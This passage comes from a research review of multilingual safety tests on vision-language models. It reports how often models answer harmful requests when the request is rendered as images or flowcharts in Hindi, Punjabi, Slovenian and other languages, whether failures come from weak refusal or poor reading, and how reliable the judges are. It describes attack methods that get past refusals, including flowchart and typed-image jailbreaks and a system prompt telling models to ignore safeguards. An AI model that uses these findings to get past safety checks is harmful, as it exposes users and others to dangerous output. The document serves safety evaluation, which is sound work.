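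*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found a similar reversal in models that fetch a web page before answering a typed request. When the request was in Chinese or Hindi instead of English, the share of harmful answers after fetching the page fell from 64.3% to 58.4% in four small open models but rose from 46.5% to 67.2% in four commercial models. The requests for which the models fetched a page varied by language, but the increase in the commercial models remained when the researchers compared the same requests across languages.

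In another part of that study, the small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. An automated audit classed only 40.0% of their non-harmful answers as real refusals. Another 51.5% were complaints about the language or answers that failed to do the task. The request was in English, so the trouble must often have come later, when the model had to read a translated page or write in another language. In the formula, difficulty with writing lowers c, the chance that an answer is usable, so a model can look safe even if it understood the request perfectly.

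It is less clear that the training method explains the difference between Qwen3-VL and the other two models, because Qwen3-VL is also newer, has a different language model, and probably had different safety training. A better test would compare versions of one model with multilingual data added at different stages.

### Hindi and Punjabi flowcharts

Makwana and colleagues turned harmful English requests into flowcharts that split each task into steps. They machine-translated the text into Hindi, Punjabi, Spanish, Romanian and German, and arranged the steps in a row, in a column or along a winding path. They gave the models each flowchart with a harmless typed instruction to analyse and complete it. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, a small version of Gemma-4, and Pangea, which supports 39 languages.

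A language model scored each reply from 1 (a complete refusal) to 5 (fully harmful), and replies that scored 4 or more counted as harmful answers. The table compares the flowcharts with the same steps typed as text and with the plain harmful question.

| Model and language | Flowchart images (range over layouts) | Same steps, typed | Plain question, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, English | 70–86% | 30% | 2% |
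| Qwen2.5-VL, Hindi | 19–53% | 64% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Punjabi | 0–4% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemma-4, English | 18–26% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma-4, Hindi | 60–74% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemma-4, Punjabi | 4–15% | 14% | 10% |
| Pangea, English | 54–72% | 20% | 2% |
| Pangea, Hindi | 0% | 32% | 34% |
| Pangea, Punjabi | 0–2% | 52% | 52% |

The typed steps are a better baseline than the plain question for measuring the effect of an image, because the plain question also differs from the flowchart in content. In Punjabi, Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers to 66% of the typed versions and almost none of the flowcharts. This drop could mean either that the model couldn't read the flowcharts or that it read them and refused.

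A reading failure is much more likely than refusal. Because r can't be more than 1, the typed result means that (1 − q)c was at least 0.66. If that value was the same for images, a harmful-answer rate of 4.3% means that r was at most 6.5%. Refusal could explain the result only if images made the model much more cautious in Punjabi. Images had the opposite effect in English, Spanish, Romanian and German, where the harmful-answer rate for flowcharts was in most cases roughly two to three times the rate for typed steps.

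Pangea shows the same pattern in both Indian languages. It gave harmful answers to about a third of the typed Hindi requests but to none of the Hindi flowcharts, in any layout. Like PALO, it seems to have learned to use typed Hindi but not to read Hindi in images.

Qwen2.5-VL in Punjabi is close to the hypothetical Model A, and better reading alone could raise its harmful-answer rate to 66% or more.

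Gemma-4's Hindi results point to a failure to refuse. A coherent harmful answer is good evidence that the model understood the request, as Oppong and colleagues argue about a Mistral model that complied with a typed Swahili request in fluent Swahili. In the horizontal layout, Gemma-4 gave harmful answers to 74% of Hindi flowcharts, so it must have understood at least that many and refused at most 26%.

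When the same Hindi steps were typed as text, Gemma-4's harmful-answer rate was only 8%. If Gemma-4 understands typed Hindi at least as well as Hindi in images, and can answer it at least as usefully, it must have refused at least 89% of the typed requests it understood. The same reasoning gives a refusal rate of at least 65% for English flowcharts. Gemma-4 therefore refused reliably in typed Hindi and fairly often in English images, but seldom in Hindi images.

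Together, the two changes raised the harmful-answer rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with typed English steps, switching to Hindi raised the rate by 6 points, and switching to horizontal flowcharts raised it by 24. Adding both increases to the starting rate of 2% gives 32%, but the actual rate was 74%. Derner and Batistič found a similar gap in Slovenian, which uses the Latin script, and this result shows one in Devanagari.

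Gemma-4 may have read the Hindi flowcharts less accurately than the English ones, which would fit the earlier suggestion that partial reading is especially dangerous. This is a guess, because Makwana and colleagues didn't test how accurately the models transcribed the flowcharts.

Gemma-4's Punjabi results are harder to interpret. The rate of harmful answers was low for both the flowcharts and the typed steps, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model refused or failed to understand. The high Hindi rate makes a reading failure plausible, since we might expect a model that could read both scripts to treat them more alike. The study doesn't report refusals separately, so it can't rule out either explanation.

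### How far these numbers can be trusted

The Hindi and Punjabi image rates are multiples of 1/47, and the English and typed rates are multiples of 1/50, so each percentage comes from a small sample of 47 or 50 requests. Gemma-4's lowest rate for Hindi flowcharts, 60%, corresponds to 28 harmful answers out of 47, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 72% (Wilson's method). The lower end is well above the 18% to 26% for English flowcharts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

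The interval covers only random variation, not translation errors or an unusual choice of requests. The three layouts use the same requests, so they aren't three independent tests.

Native speakers rated some of the replies to check the language model's scores. Their harmful-answer rates for Gemma-4 in Hindi were 72%, 58% and 68%, all within 3 points of the automatic ones. Makwana and colleagues report differences of 1% to 6% for Gemma-4, but their figures for Punjabi in the vertical layout differ by more. There, the language model counted 15% of replies as harmful and the native speakers counted 2%. The Hindi finding therefore looks reliable, while Gemma-4's harmful-answer rate in Punjabi may be even lower than the table shows.

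The paper's discussion also overgeneralises when it states that Hindi and Punjabi had the lowest harmful-answer rates across all models. For Gemma-4, Hindi had the highest rate of any language in every layout. This is the study's clearest example of refusal failing in a non-Latin script.

### How Qwen2.5-VL misread Hindi

Makwana and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL's replies to one Hindi request for a bomb-making tutorial. When they typed the steps, the model identified the danger, declined and offered advice on safe handling instead. It didn't refuse when given any of the three flowcharts, but it didn't help with the request either.

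The Hindi word for bomb, बम, is often written "bam" in Latin letters. In the horizontal layout, the model read the first step as "Bam Kensing" and interpreted the flowchart as a plan for preparing for an exam. In the winding layout, it took "bam" to mean bamboo and explained how to cut and glue canes. In the vertical layout, it kept the word "bam" and described a craft project with foam sheets and plastic bags.

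These replies suggest that the model recognised some of the letters but did not understand the word. It then invented a harmless task that fitted those letters. Unlike PALO's repetitive filler, the answers are organised and look helpful, so someone who saw only the reply about bamboo might not realise that anything had gone wrong.

The example shows how a reading failure can happen, but not how common such failures are. It covers one request and one model, and the refusal of the typed version isn't typical, because Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers to 64% of the typed Hindi versions. The model also gave harmful answers to 53% of the Hindi flowcharts in the vertical layout, so it must have been able to read more than half of them.

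With the same words in each layout, this model's harmful-answer rate in Hindi was 19% in the horizontal layout, 53% in the vertical one and 40% in the winding one. Comparing these rates with the English ones gives a rough estimate of r, assuming that the model read all the English flowcharts and would treat a Hindi flowchart it understood the same way.

| Layout | English | Hindi | Estimated r, Hindi | Punjabi | Estimated r, Punjabi |
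|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 84% | 19% | 23% | 4% | 5% |
| Vertical | 70% | 53% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Winding | 86% | 40% | 47% | 4% | 5% |

If the estimates are roughly right, Qwen2.5-VL understood about a quarter of the Hindi flowcharts in the horizontal layout and three-quarters in the vertical one. A researcher who tested only one layout could have concluded either that the model can barely read Hindi or that it reads Hindi fairly well, depending on the layout.

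One possible reason is that a long row of boxes makes a very wide image, which leaves little room for each letter. Makwana and colleagues also tested five-step flowcharts, which should leave more room. The harmful-answer rate for horizontal Hindi flowcharts rose from 19% to 33%, which fits this explanation, but each group had fewer than 50 requests, so the increase could be due to chance. In Punjabi, the rate stayed between 2% and 4% in every layout, so shorter flowcharts did not make the script readable for this model.

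## When a model can read the text, does it refuse equally in every language?

Models often refuse less in some languages than in others, even when they can read the text. All three models that Derner and Batistič tested refused Slovenian requests in images less often than English ones, and misreading can't explain the whole difference. The evidence for non-Latin scripts is less direct, because the larger tests mix rendered text with other kinds of picture or don't count refusals separately. Harmful answers have become rarer from one Qwen version to the next, but they have fallen more in English and Chinese than in eight other languages.

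### Seven languages in the Latin script

Derner and Batistič drew three samples of 140 harmful prompts from a public English set, each with 20 prompts for each of seven types of harm. They tested every language with the same prompts. The table shows rates of harmful answers averaged over the three samples, which gave similar results.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini, typed | GPT-4.1 mini, image | Llama 4 Scout, typed | Llama 4 Scout, image | Qwen2-VL, typed | Qwen2-VL, image |
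|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 5% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Spanish | 1% | 10% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| French | 1% | 13% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| German | 2% | 19% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| Czech | 1% | 15% | 4% | 19% | 2% | 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% | 21% | 5% | 22% | 9% | 29% |
| Valencian | 1% | 32% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 16% |

For GPT-4.1 mini on rendered Slovenian, adding the separate effects of image and language predicts a rate of only 6%, but the actual rate was 21%. Adding the 4-point increase that images cause in English also predicts 5% or 6% for the other five languages, but their actual rates ranged from 10% in Spanish to 32% in Valencian, a variety of Catalan. German reached 19% despite having plenty of text online, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages.

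Qwen2-VL shows a narrower pattern. Its rate was 19 points higher than the predicted sum in Czech and Slovenian and 10 points higher in Valencian, but only 2 points higher in German and French. In Spanish, it matched the sum.

The effects could also reasonably be multiplied instead of added. In GPT-4.1 mini, using an image multiplied the English rate by five and using Slovenian doubled the typed rate, which together would turn 1% into 10%. That is less than half of the actual 21%, but the published rates are whole numbers, so a typed English rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% would appear as 1%. Allowing for rounding, multiplying could give anything from under 5% to over 25%. The Qwen2-VL results are clearer. After allowing for rounding, multiplying gives at most about 22% for rendered Slovenian and 6% for rendered Czech, compared with actual rates of 29% and 22%.

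Llama 4 Scout's English result is the only one of the 21 comparisons in which the image lowered the rate. The model was more cautious with images, refusing 84% of the English requests in images and 74% of the typed ones. But its typed rate in English, 11%, is unusually high, more than double its typed rate in any other language, and Derner and Batistič don't explain why. The sum also doesn't work for this model, because subtracting the 7-point English drop from its other typed rates gives negative numbers. A direct comparison still shows that images raised the rate by 15 points in Czech and 17 in Slovenian, but by no more than 4 in the remaining languages.

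The refusal rates help separate weak refusal from poor reading. The next table gives the possible range for q, the chance that a model refuses a request it has understood, calculated as before.

| Model | English, image | Slovenian, typed | Slovenian, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81–94% | 79–98% | 54–72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84–95% | 73–94% | 53–71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 86–97% | 75–89% | 52–64% |

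For all three models, the whole range for Slovenian images lies below the ranges for typed Slovenian and English images. If the judge's labels are roughly right, the models understood many requests in Slovenian images and refused a smaller share of those than they did in typed Slovenian or English images. The range for Czech images is also below the range for English images for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL, as is the range for Valencian images for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2-VL.

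Reading errors could still play a part, because a model may understand a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to refuse it. Putting long requests on a single line made some images very wide, which may have made the text harder to read, as the horizontal layout seemed to do in the Hindi flowcharts. A model could also easily misread Czech and Slovenian letters such as č and š, but accents alone are a weak explanation because Qwen2-VL's rate hardly rose in French, which also uses them. A transcription test on the same images would have helped show how well the models read the text.

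Derner and Batistič also ran every condition with a typed English system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that told it to ignore its safeguards. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 mini refused requests in images more often in all seven languages and gave fewer harmful answers in six of them. In Valencian, for instance, harmful answers fell from 32% to 21%. Derner and Batistič suggest that the prompt may have triggered the model's safety training. This would fit the evidence that refusal depends heavily on typed text, because without the system prompt the model received no typed words. In Llama 4 Scout, however, the prompt raised the harmful-answer rate for images in six languages.

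The rate of harmful answers also varied with the type of harm. Averaged over the models and languages, it was 17% for images requesting discriminatory content and 8% for those about drugs. The study doesn't break these figures down by language, so it's unclear whether the Slovenian gap comes from a few types of harm.

### Harm in the picture and harm in the typed text

Lingua-SafetyBench covers more scripts than Derner and Batistič's test, but it doesn't isolate rendered text. Shi and colleagues divided the set into two parts. In the image-led part, the picture carries most of the harm and the typed question sounds harmless. In the text-led part, the typed request is openly harmful and the picture isn't. They tested 11 open models and compared English and Chinese with the other eight languages as a group.

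| Model family | Image-led, English and Chinese | Image-led, other eight | Text-led, English and Chinese | Text-led, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.9% | 24.8% | 36.4% | 29.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 49.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 24.8% | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 45.9% | 42.8% | 61.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6% | 35.9% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8% | 37.4% | 49.7% | 56.6% |
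| Qwen3-VL | 26.4% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 35.7% |
| Average | 34.39% | 31.72% | 44.14% | 47.94% |

On average, models gave more harmful answers in English and Chinese when the harmful content was in the picture than when it was in the typed text. The reverse was true in the other languages. The average weights each model family equally, although the three Qwen rows cover seven of the 11 models.

The two parts contain different requests, so the difference between 34.39% and 44.14% doesn't measure the effect of moving a request out of an image. These models may answer the openly harmful requests more readily regardless of where the text appears. Comparing languages within one part is fairer because the same requests are translated into every language.

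Even within the image-led part, a language gap is only limited evidence about reading, because a third of the pictures contain no words. The average harmful-answer rate was 21.2% for wordless pictures, 35.5% for images with only a key phrase, and 40.1% for images with both a phrase and a picture. Shi and colleagues report these rates for all ten languages combined and don't break down the text-only results by language. If the wordless pictures had no language gap, the 2.7-point gap for the whole part would come from a 4-point gap in pictures with words. That gap could also come from the typed question, which is in the same language as the phrase.

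Models did seem to use the rendered phrases in at least some of the other eight languages. If the phrases had made no difference there, those languages would have had a rate of about 31.7% for every type of picture, and the ten-language average for wordless pictures would have been at least 25%. The actual average was 21.2%. But the typed questions also vary with the type of picture, so they may account for some of the difference.

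Shi and colleagues think models gave fewer harmful answers in the other languages because they understood the images less well. In one example, a model answered an English request about malware but misread the Arabic version and gave an off-target answer. When the harm was in the typed text instead, the model refused a malware request in English but answered it in Arabic.

Their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL support this explanation, at least for Arabic. Its harmful-answer rate in Arabic was 29.3% in the image-led part, the lowest of the ten languages, and 68.7% in the text-led part, the second highest, so the model could answer harmful requests in typed Arabic. Four of the languages also appear in the PM4Bench reading test described earlier and rank in the same order in both.

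| Language | Average reading score in PM4Bench | Qwen2-VL-7B, image-led | Qwen2-VL-7B, text-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6 | 44.4% | 60.5% |
| Chinese | 17.9 | 43.3% | 63.4% |
| Russian | 12.4 | 35.3% | 58.7% |
| Arabic | 2.3 | 29.3% | 68.7% |

Harmful answers are more common in the languages with higher reading scores when the harmful content is in the image, but there is no such pattern when it is in the typed text. Four languages are too few to establish a relationship, and the reading scores are averages over other models.

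The image-led gap also appears in all three sources of test material. For three of the models, Shi and colleagues separated the pairs from MM-SafetyBench, the pairs from VLGuard and the newly written pairs. English and Chinese had the higher rate in all nine comparisons, although the gap in the new material was only 1 to 3 points.

The text-led results are closer to a test of typed refusal, but the attached picture affects them too. When Shi and colleagues removed it for the same three models, the average harmful-answer rate fell from 43.8% to 19.1% in English and Chinese, and from 47.9% to 28.2% in the other languages. Replacing the picture with random noise gave rates of 34.4% and 36.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment, adding an image made most models more cautious, so the effect seems to vary between models. However, the typed requests often refer to "the image", so a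 model given no image may have asked for one instead of answering, which would lower the rate without the model being more cautious.

The language gap in these three models was 9 points without a picture, compared with 4 in the original test, which included one. Attaching a picture can therefore hide part of the difference between languages in how often models refuse typed requests, because it raises the rate of harmful answers more in English and Chinese than in the other languages.

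### Whole requests in images in ten languages

Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating rendered text in the *PM4Bench* safety test. They translated the 500 SafeBench requests into nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Thai, and presented each request both as an image containing only the text and as typed text with no image. Both versions used the wording from FigStep, which asks the model to fill in a list, so harmful answers were common even in typed English.

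Nine of the 11 models gave fewer harmful answers when the request was in an image, the opposite of what Derner and Batistič found. The table shows five of the models. The last two columns show how much the rates vary between languages, measured by standard deviation.

| Model | Reading score | Harmful, typed | Harmful, image | Spread, typed (points) | Spread, image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
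| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 13.5 | 62.5% | 62.8% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 13.3 | 50.4% | 43.1% | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 42.2% | 20.4% | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| QVQ-72B | 11.7 | 16.1% | 37.5% | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 3.9 | 40.6% | 19.4% | 7.7 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o and InternVL look equally safe on requests in images, but probably for different reasons. InternVL was one of the worst models at reading text in images, and the earlier estimates suggest that it understood far fewer Arabic questions in images than English ones. Misreading would lower its harmful-answer rate much more in some languages than in others, which fits the wider spread in its rates between languages. GPT-4o's reading also varied a lot between languages, but its harmful-answer rate halved with no increase in spread, so extra caution about requests in images seems a better explanation for its lower rate.

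Reading ability does seem to matter across the 11 models. The six models that read best gave harmful answers to 43% of typed requests and 37% of requests in images. For the five that read worst, the rate fell from 46% to 25%. QVQ, one of the six best, gave harmful answers more often when requests were in images. Without it, the rate for the best group falls by 11 points, still only about half the fall for the worst group.

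Gao and colleagues also conclude, from differences between languages, that better reading makes harmful answers more likely. In eight of the 11 models, the correlation between a language's reading accuracy and its safety score was stronger than 0.5. As with their other correlations, ten languages are too few to make a value just above 0.5 convincing. Their judge labelled each reply only as harmful or safe, so an off-target answer counted the same as a refusal. In nine of the 11 models, rates varied more between languages for rendered text than for typed text, but the results don't show how much of that variation comes from refusal.

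### What changes when models read better

If models give fewer harmful answers in languages such as Arabic because they read them poorly, a newer model that reads them better could be less safe in those languages. It could also be safer if refusal improves too. The harmful-answer rate alone can't show whether reading or refusal has changed, but the order of the languages gives a clue.

Suppose a model reads 95% of English images and 50% of Arabic ones. In each language, it refuses half of the requests it understands and gives a usable answer to the rest. Its harmful-answer rate is 47.5% in English and 25% in Arabic. An update then raises Arabic reading to 90% and refusal to 75% in both languages. The rates are now 23.8% and 22.5%, so the gap has nearly closed. The Arabic rate can't exceed the English rate as long as the model reads English at least as well and refuses equally in both languages.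 If refusal in Arabic had reached only 65%, the Arabic rate would be 31.5%, higher than both the English rate and the Arabic rate before the update.

A higher rate in English can therefore come from better reading or weaker refusal. But if the model reads English better and its answers are equally usable in both languages, a higher rate in the other language must come from weaker refusal in that language.

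The table shows how far the harmful-answer rate in the other eight languages of Lingua-SafetyBench is above or below the rate in English and Chinese. The first three rows are averages over small models, and the last three are for stronger models that Shi and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | Image-led gap (points) | Text-led gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | −7.7 | +2.5 |
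| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | −0.4 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B, 4B and 8B | +3.5 | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −4.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.5 | +20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | −2.1 | +13.4 |

The small Qwen models follow the pattern in the example. In the image-led part, the gap between English and Chinese and the other languages nearly closed with Qwen2.5-VL and reversed with Qwen3-VL, whose rate was 26.37% in English and Chinese and 29.84% in the other languages. The reversal is evidence that the models refuse less in the other languages, provided they don't read those languages better than English and Chinese. It is only partly evidence about text in images, because the image-led part also includes wordless pictures and typed questions.

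Most of the change came from English and Chinese, where the rate fell by 17 points over the three versions. In the other languages it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%, then fell to 29.8%. The small rise could mean that reading improved faster than refusal, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure reading in these models. The versions also differ in size, which could easily account for a 1.5-point change.

The reversal doesn't appear in the stronger models. Gemini 3 had an image-led rate of 24.67% in English and Chinese and 22.58% in the other languages, and the larger Qwen3-VL model also had a higher rate in English and Chinese. If better reading simply exposed weak refusal, the reversal should be at least as clear in these two models as in the small Qwen models.

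However, the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 300 image-led requests in English and Chinese and 1,200 in the other languages. With samples of that size, the 95% margin of error on Gemini's 2.1-point gap is more than 5 points. Gemini may have had the same rate in both groups, so its result is very weak evidence for or against the idea.

The text-led gap is much clearer. It grew from 2.5 points in Qwen2-VL to 7.0 in Qwen2.5-VL and 11.9 in Qwen3-VL. The rate of harmful answers fell by 65% in English and Chinese, but by only 49% in the other languages. Gemini 3 and the larger Qwen3-VL have gaps of 13 and 20 points, which are far too large to be due to chance, even in a small sample. Malik and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3-VL, which gave more harmful answers to typed requests in Hindi and Bengali than in English.

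Shi and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models benefit English and Chinese the most. The evidence is better for newer models than for larger ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a text-led gap of 2.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the small Qwen2.5-VL models, but the sample is too small to be sure that the larger model's gap is narrower.

Recent models don't necessarily refuse typed requests less reliably in some languages than in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harmful-answer rate of 0.2% on typed requests in both Arabic and Bengali. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had rates of 3.4% in Arabic and 14.0% in Bengali. The requests included no images, so these results don't show whether the Qwen model would refuse as reliably when reading Arabic or Bengali in a picture.

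### Photographs with translated questions

MSTS pairs typed questions with photographs of people or ordinary objects, such as a bottle of bleach. Röttger and colleagues translated the questions and used the same photographs in every language. The model therefore never has to read a request in an image, though some photographs may include a product label.

Their multilingual test had 200 questions in each language, all of the form "Should I do this?" A safe reply counts as "safe by accident" if it shows no sign that the model recognised the danger. The table shows the results for MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open model from 2024. The last column covers refusals and replies that warned of the danger or discussed when the action might be acceptable.

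| Language | Harmful | Safe by accident | Refused or addressed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 12.5% | 85.0% |
| Chinese | 0.5% | 21.5% | 78.0% |
| French | 11.0% | 20.0% | 69.0% |
| Korean | 7.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| Farsi | 4.0% | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Arabic | 3.0% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| Hindi | 36.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% |

The model gave harmful answers at the same rate in Arabic and English, but it addressed the danger six times as often in English. Its replies in Arabic and Farsi were often nonsense, including repeated Chinese characters. The photographs were identical across languages, so the typed language must have caused the problem.

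The Hindi result needs a different explanation. Röttger and colleagues inspected the replies and found that the model started with "yes" far more often in Hindi than in any other language. In this test, an encouraging "yes" to a dangerous question counts as harmful. A model could say "yes" without recognising the danger, so some of these replies may have been harmful by accident. Hindi also raises the average considerably. The harmful-answer rate across the other nine translated languages is 4.7%, not far above the English rate.

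GPT-4o, the other model in the multilingual test, gave no harmful answers in any language. About 7% of its replies were safe by accident, in English and on average in the other languages. So a model can be equally safe in 11 languages when the questions are short, typed and plainly dangerous. Röttger and colleagues expect harder prompts could still reveal differences.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) extended MSTS to Japanese and tested newer models. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and a safe reply also had to be informative to score high. The table shows the share of replies that were harmful and the share that were safe but unhelpful.

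| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Japanese | Safe but useless, English | Safe but useless, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.8% | 10.0% | 0% | 42.5% |
| InternVL3 | 11.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 47.4% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 18.5% | 7.5% | 35.3% | 87.5% |

The two commercial models were about equally safe in English and Japanese. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 gave more than twice as many harmful answers in Japanese as in English, and their useless replies increased even more. LLM-JP-4-VL, a Japanese model, appears safer in Japanese than in English, mainly because it gave extremely short replies such as "no". That is the right answer to "Should I drink this?", but it doesn't show that the model recognised the bottle.

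Noe and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary because only one researcher rated the English replies, while at least two people rated the Japanese ones. With at most 80 replies per model and language, a difference of 6 percentage points is only five replies. A content filter on the service that hosted GPT-5 also blocked some requests. GPT-5's Japanese percentages are consistent with only 63 of 80 requests getting a reply, so the model may never have received some of the most dangerous questions.

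The study also recorded whether each model recognised the photograph, separately from whether its reply was safe. Of the 38 clear recognition failures in Japanese, 25 led to safe but useless replies, four to good ones and nine to harmful ones, such as advice to do something dangerous that the user hadn't asked about. Misunderstanding a picture therefore usually prevents a harmful answer, but the formula for harmful answers assumes that it always does. That assumption is more reasonable for step-by-step instructions, which a model can hardly write without understanding the request, than for a question it can answer with "yes".

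## How much do the results depend on translation, judges and the grouping of languages?

Differences of a few percentage points between languages can depend on how researchers translated the requests, judged the replies and grouped the languages. In one model's results on Lingua-SafetyBench, harmful answers to image-led requests were 7.5 points more common in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages. Grouping the same ten languages by script shrinks the gap to 1.4 points. Larger effects are harder to attribute to these choices. Gemma-4 gave harmful answers to 74% of Hindi flowcharts and to 8% of typed versions of the same steps, which used the same translation.

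### Translation and rendering

Suppose a model refuses 80% of well-translated requests, gives harmful answers to 15% and gives off-target replies to the other 5%. If the translation garbles one request in ten and the model's replies to those are all off target, refusals fall to 72% and harmful answers to 13.5%.

A translation can also soften a request, so that a demand for help with fraud reads like a general question about fraud. If this happens to one request in ten and the model answers all the softened requests, refusals again fall to 72%. The harmful-answer rate is then 13.5% if the judge correctly rates those answers as harmless, and 23.5% if it rates them as harmful.

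The second mistake is more likely when the judge sees the original English request instead of the translation. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the English question, to help it interpret the request, along with the untranslated reply. GPT-5 therefore could not detect when an Arabic version had lost its harmful meaning. Leaving the reply untranslated seems sensible, since *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found in preliminary tests that judges were more accurate with untranslated replies.

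Careful review removes many faulty items. Shi and colleagues had at least two people who knew the language check each image-text pair. They discarded 45,000 of 145,440 candidates and corrected 18.48% of the pairs they kept. These figures also cover problems such as poor pictures, so they aren't translation error rates. For MSTS, native speakers looked at the photographs while translating the questions, so they could match the grammatical gender of pronouns to the person or object shown.

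Machine translation with a spot check is cheaper, but the check only estimates the number of errors. If a reviewer finds no errors in 50 randomly chosen prompts, up to about 6% of the full set could still be wrong. If the reviewer finds errors, similar ones remain in the unchecked prompts. The risk of translation errors varies by language and seems to be higher in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in the nine languages that Deng and colleagues tested.

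Rendering text as an image adds errors that typed text doesn't have. A font that lacks a character usually shows an empty box. Simple drawing software places characters one by one in the order they are stored, which can leave Arabic letters unjoined and running from left to right. In Hindi, the vowel sign in कि can end up on the wrong side of the consonant. Software that reverses a whole Arabic passage before splitting it into lines puts the last words at the top.

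Shi and colleagues used fonts made for each script, set Arabic from right to left, and had people check that the text was readable. The checkers need to know the language, since someone who doesn't read Hindi might not notice a misplaced vowel sign.

Rendering faults and a model's failure to read have the same effect on the results, since both lower the harmful-answer rate for images and leave the rate for typed requests unchanged. Gemma-4 gave many harmful answers to the Hindi flowcharts, which shows that most of them were legible. None of the three models gave many harmful answers to the Punjabi flowcharts, so those results alone can't rule out faulty images.

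### How reliable are the judges?

Shi and colleagues compared two LLM judges with human labels on 3,840 replies, 384 per language. Both judges matched the human labels most often in English and least often in Finnish.

| Language | GPT-5 | Qwen-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.83% | 95.57% |
| Chinese | 95.05% | 94.01% |
| Arabic | 92.71% | 91.15% |
| Norwegian | 91.93% | 91.41% |
| Finnish | 91.41% | 90.63% |

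GPT-5's judgments differed from human judgments on 33 Finnish replies and 16 English ones. If all 33 Finnish differences went in the same direction, they would shift the Finnish harmful-answer rate by 8.6 points, which is more than the average gap between language groups in either part of the benchmark. If they were evenly split, they would cancel out. The agreement rates don't show which case is closer to the truth.

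Rescoring the replies with Qwen-Guard did not change the main pattern. For image-led requests, the average gap between the two groups of languages, English and Chinese versus the rest, grew from 2.7 to 3.2 points. The text-led gap, which runs the other way, grew from 3.8 to 4.8 points. The small Qwen3-VL models still gave more harmful answers to image-led requests in languages other than English and Chinese, but the difference fell from 3.5 to 2.3 points.

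The evidence that larger models mainly benefit English and Chinese is weaker when Qwen-Guard judges the answers instead of GPT-5. By GPT-5's labels, the relative reduction in harmful answers from moving to a larger Qwen3-VL model was 13.5 percentage points greater in those two languages than in the others. By Qwen-Guard's labels, the difference was 5.5 points. Qwen-Guard is also not a fully independent check on GPT-5, because both judges agree with people least often in Finnish and may make the same mistakes there.

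When harmful answers are rare, a judge can match human labels on most answers and still be poor at detecting harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues tested eight safety classifiers on 4,000 human-labelled English replies, of which about 4.5% were harmful. The best, Gemini 1.5, caught 68% of the harmful replies (its recall), but only 53% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Those figures imply that its labels matched the human labels about 96% of the time, as often as GPT-5's did in English on Lingua-SafetyBench. GPT-5's agreement is better evidence of accuracy because harmful answers are far more common in that benchmark.

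The harmful-answer rate that a classifier reports is

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Reported rate if the true rate is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 52% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53% | 68% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 91% | 21.6% |

Claude 3.5 would give the correct rate of harmful replies even though it missed about half of them, because it wrongly flagged as many harmless ones. A judge could therefore get the English rate right but the Hindi rate wrong, since the numbers of missed and wrongly flagged replies might differ in Hindi. These classifiers date from 2024 and newer ones are probably better, but any judge can have this problem.

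Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure because it corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how well a judge's labels agree with human labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For models' replies to typed requests in Indian languages, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi when the only labels were safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026) had GPT-4o choose between safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and found a kappa of about 0.64 across 12 languages. The studies differ in other ways, but the extra labels probably make the task harder. The lower figure may be the better guide here, since a test of whether models refuse has to distinguish refusals from other safe replies.

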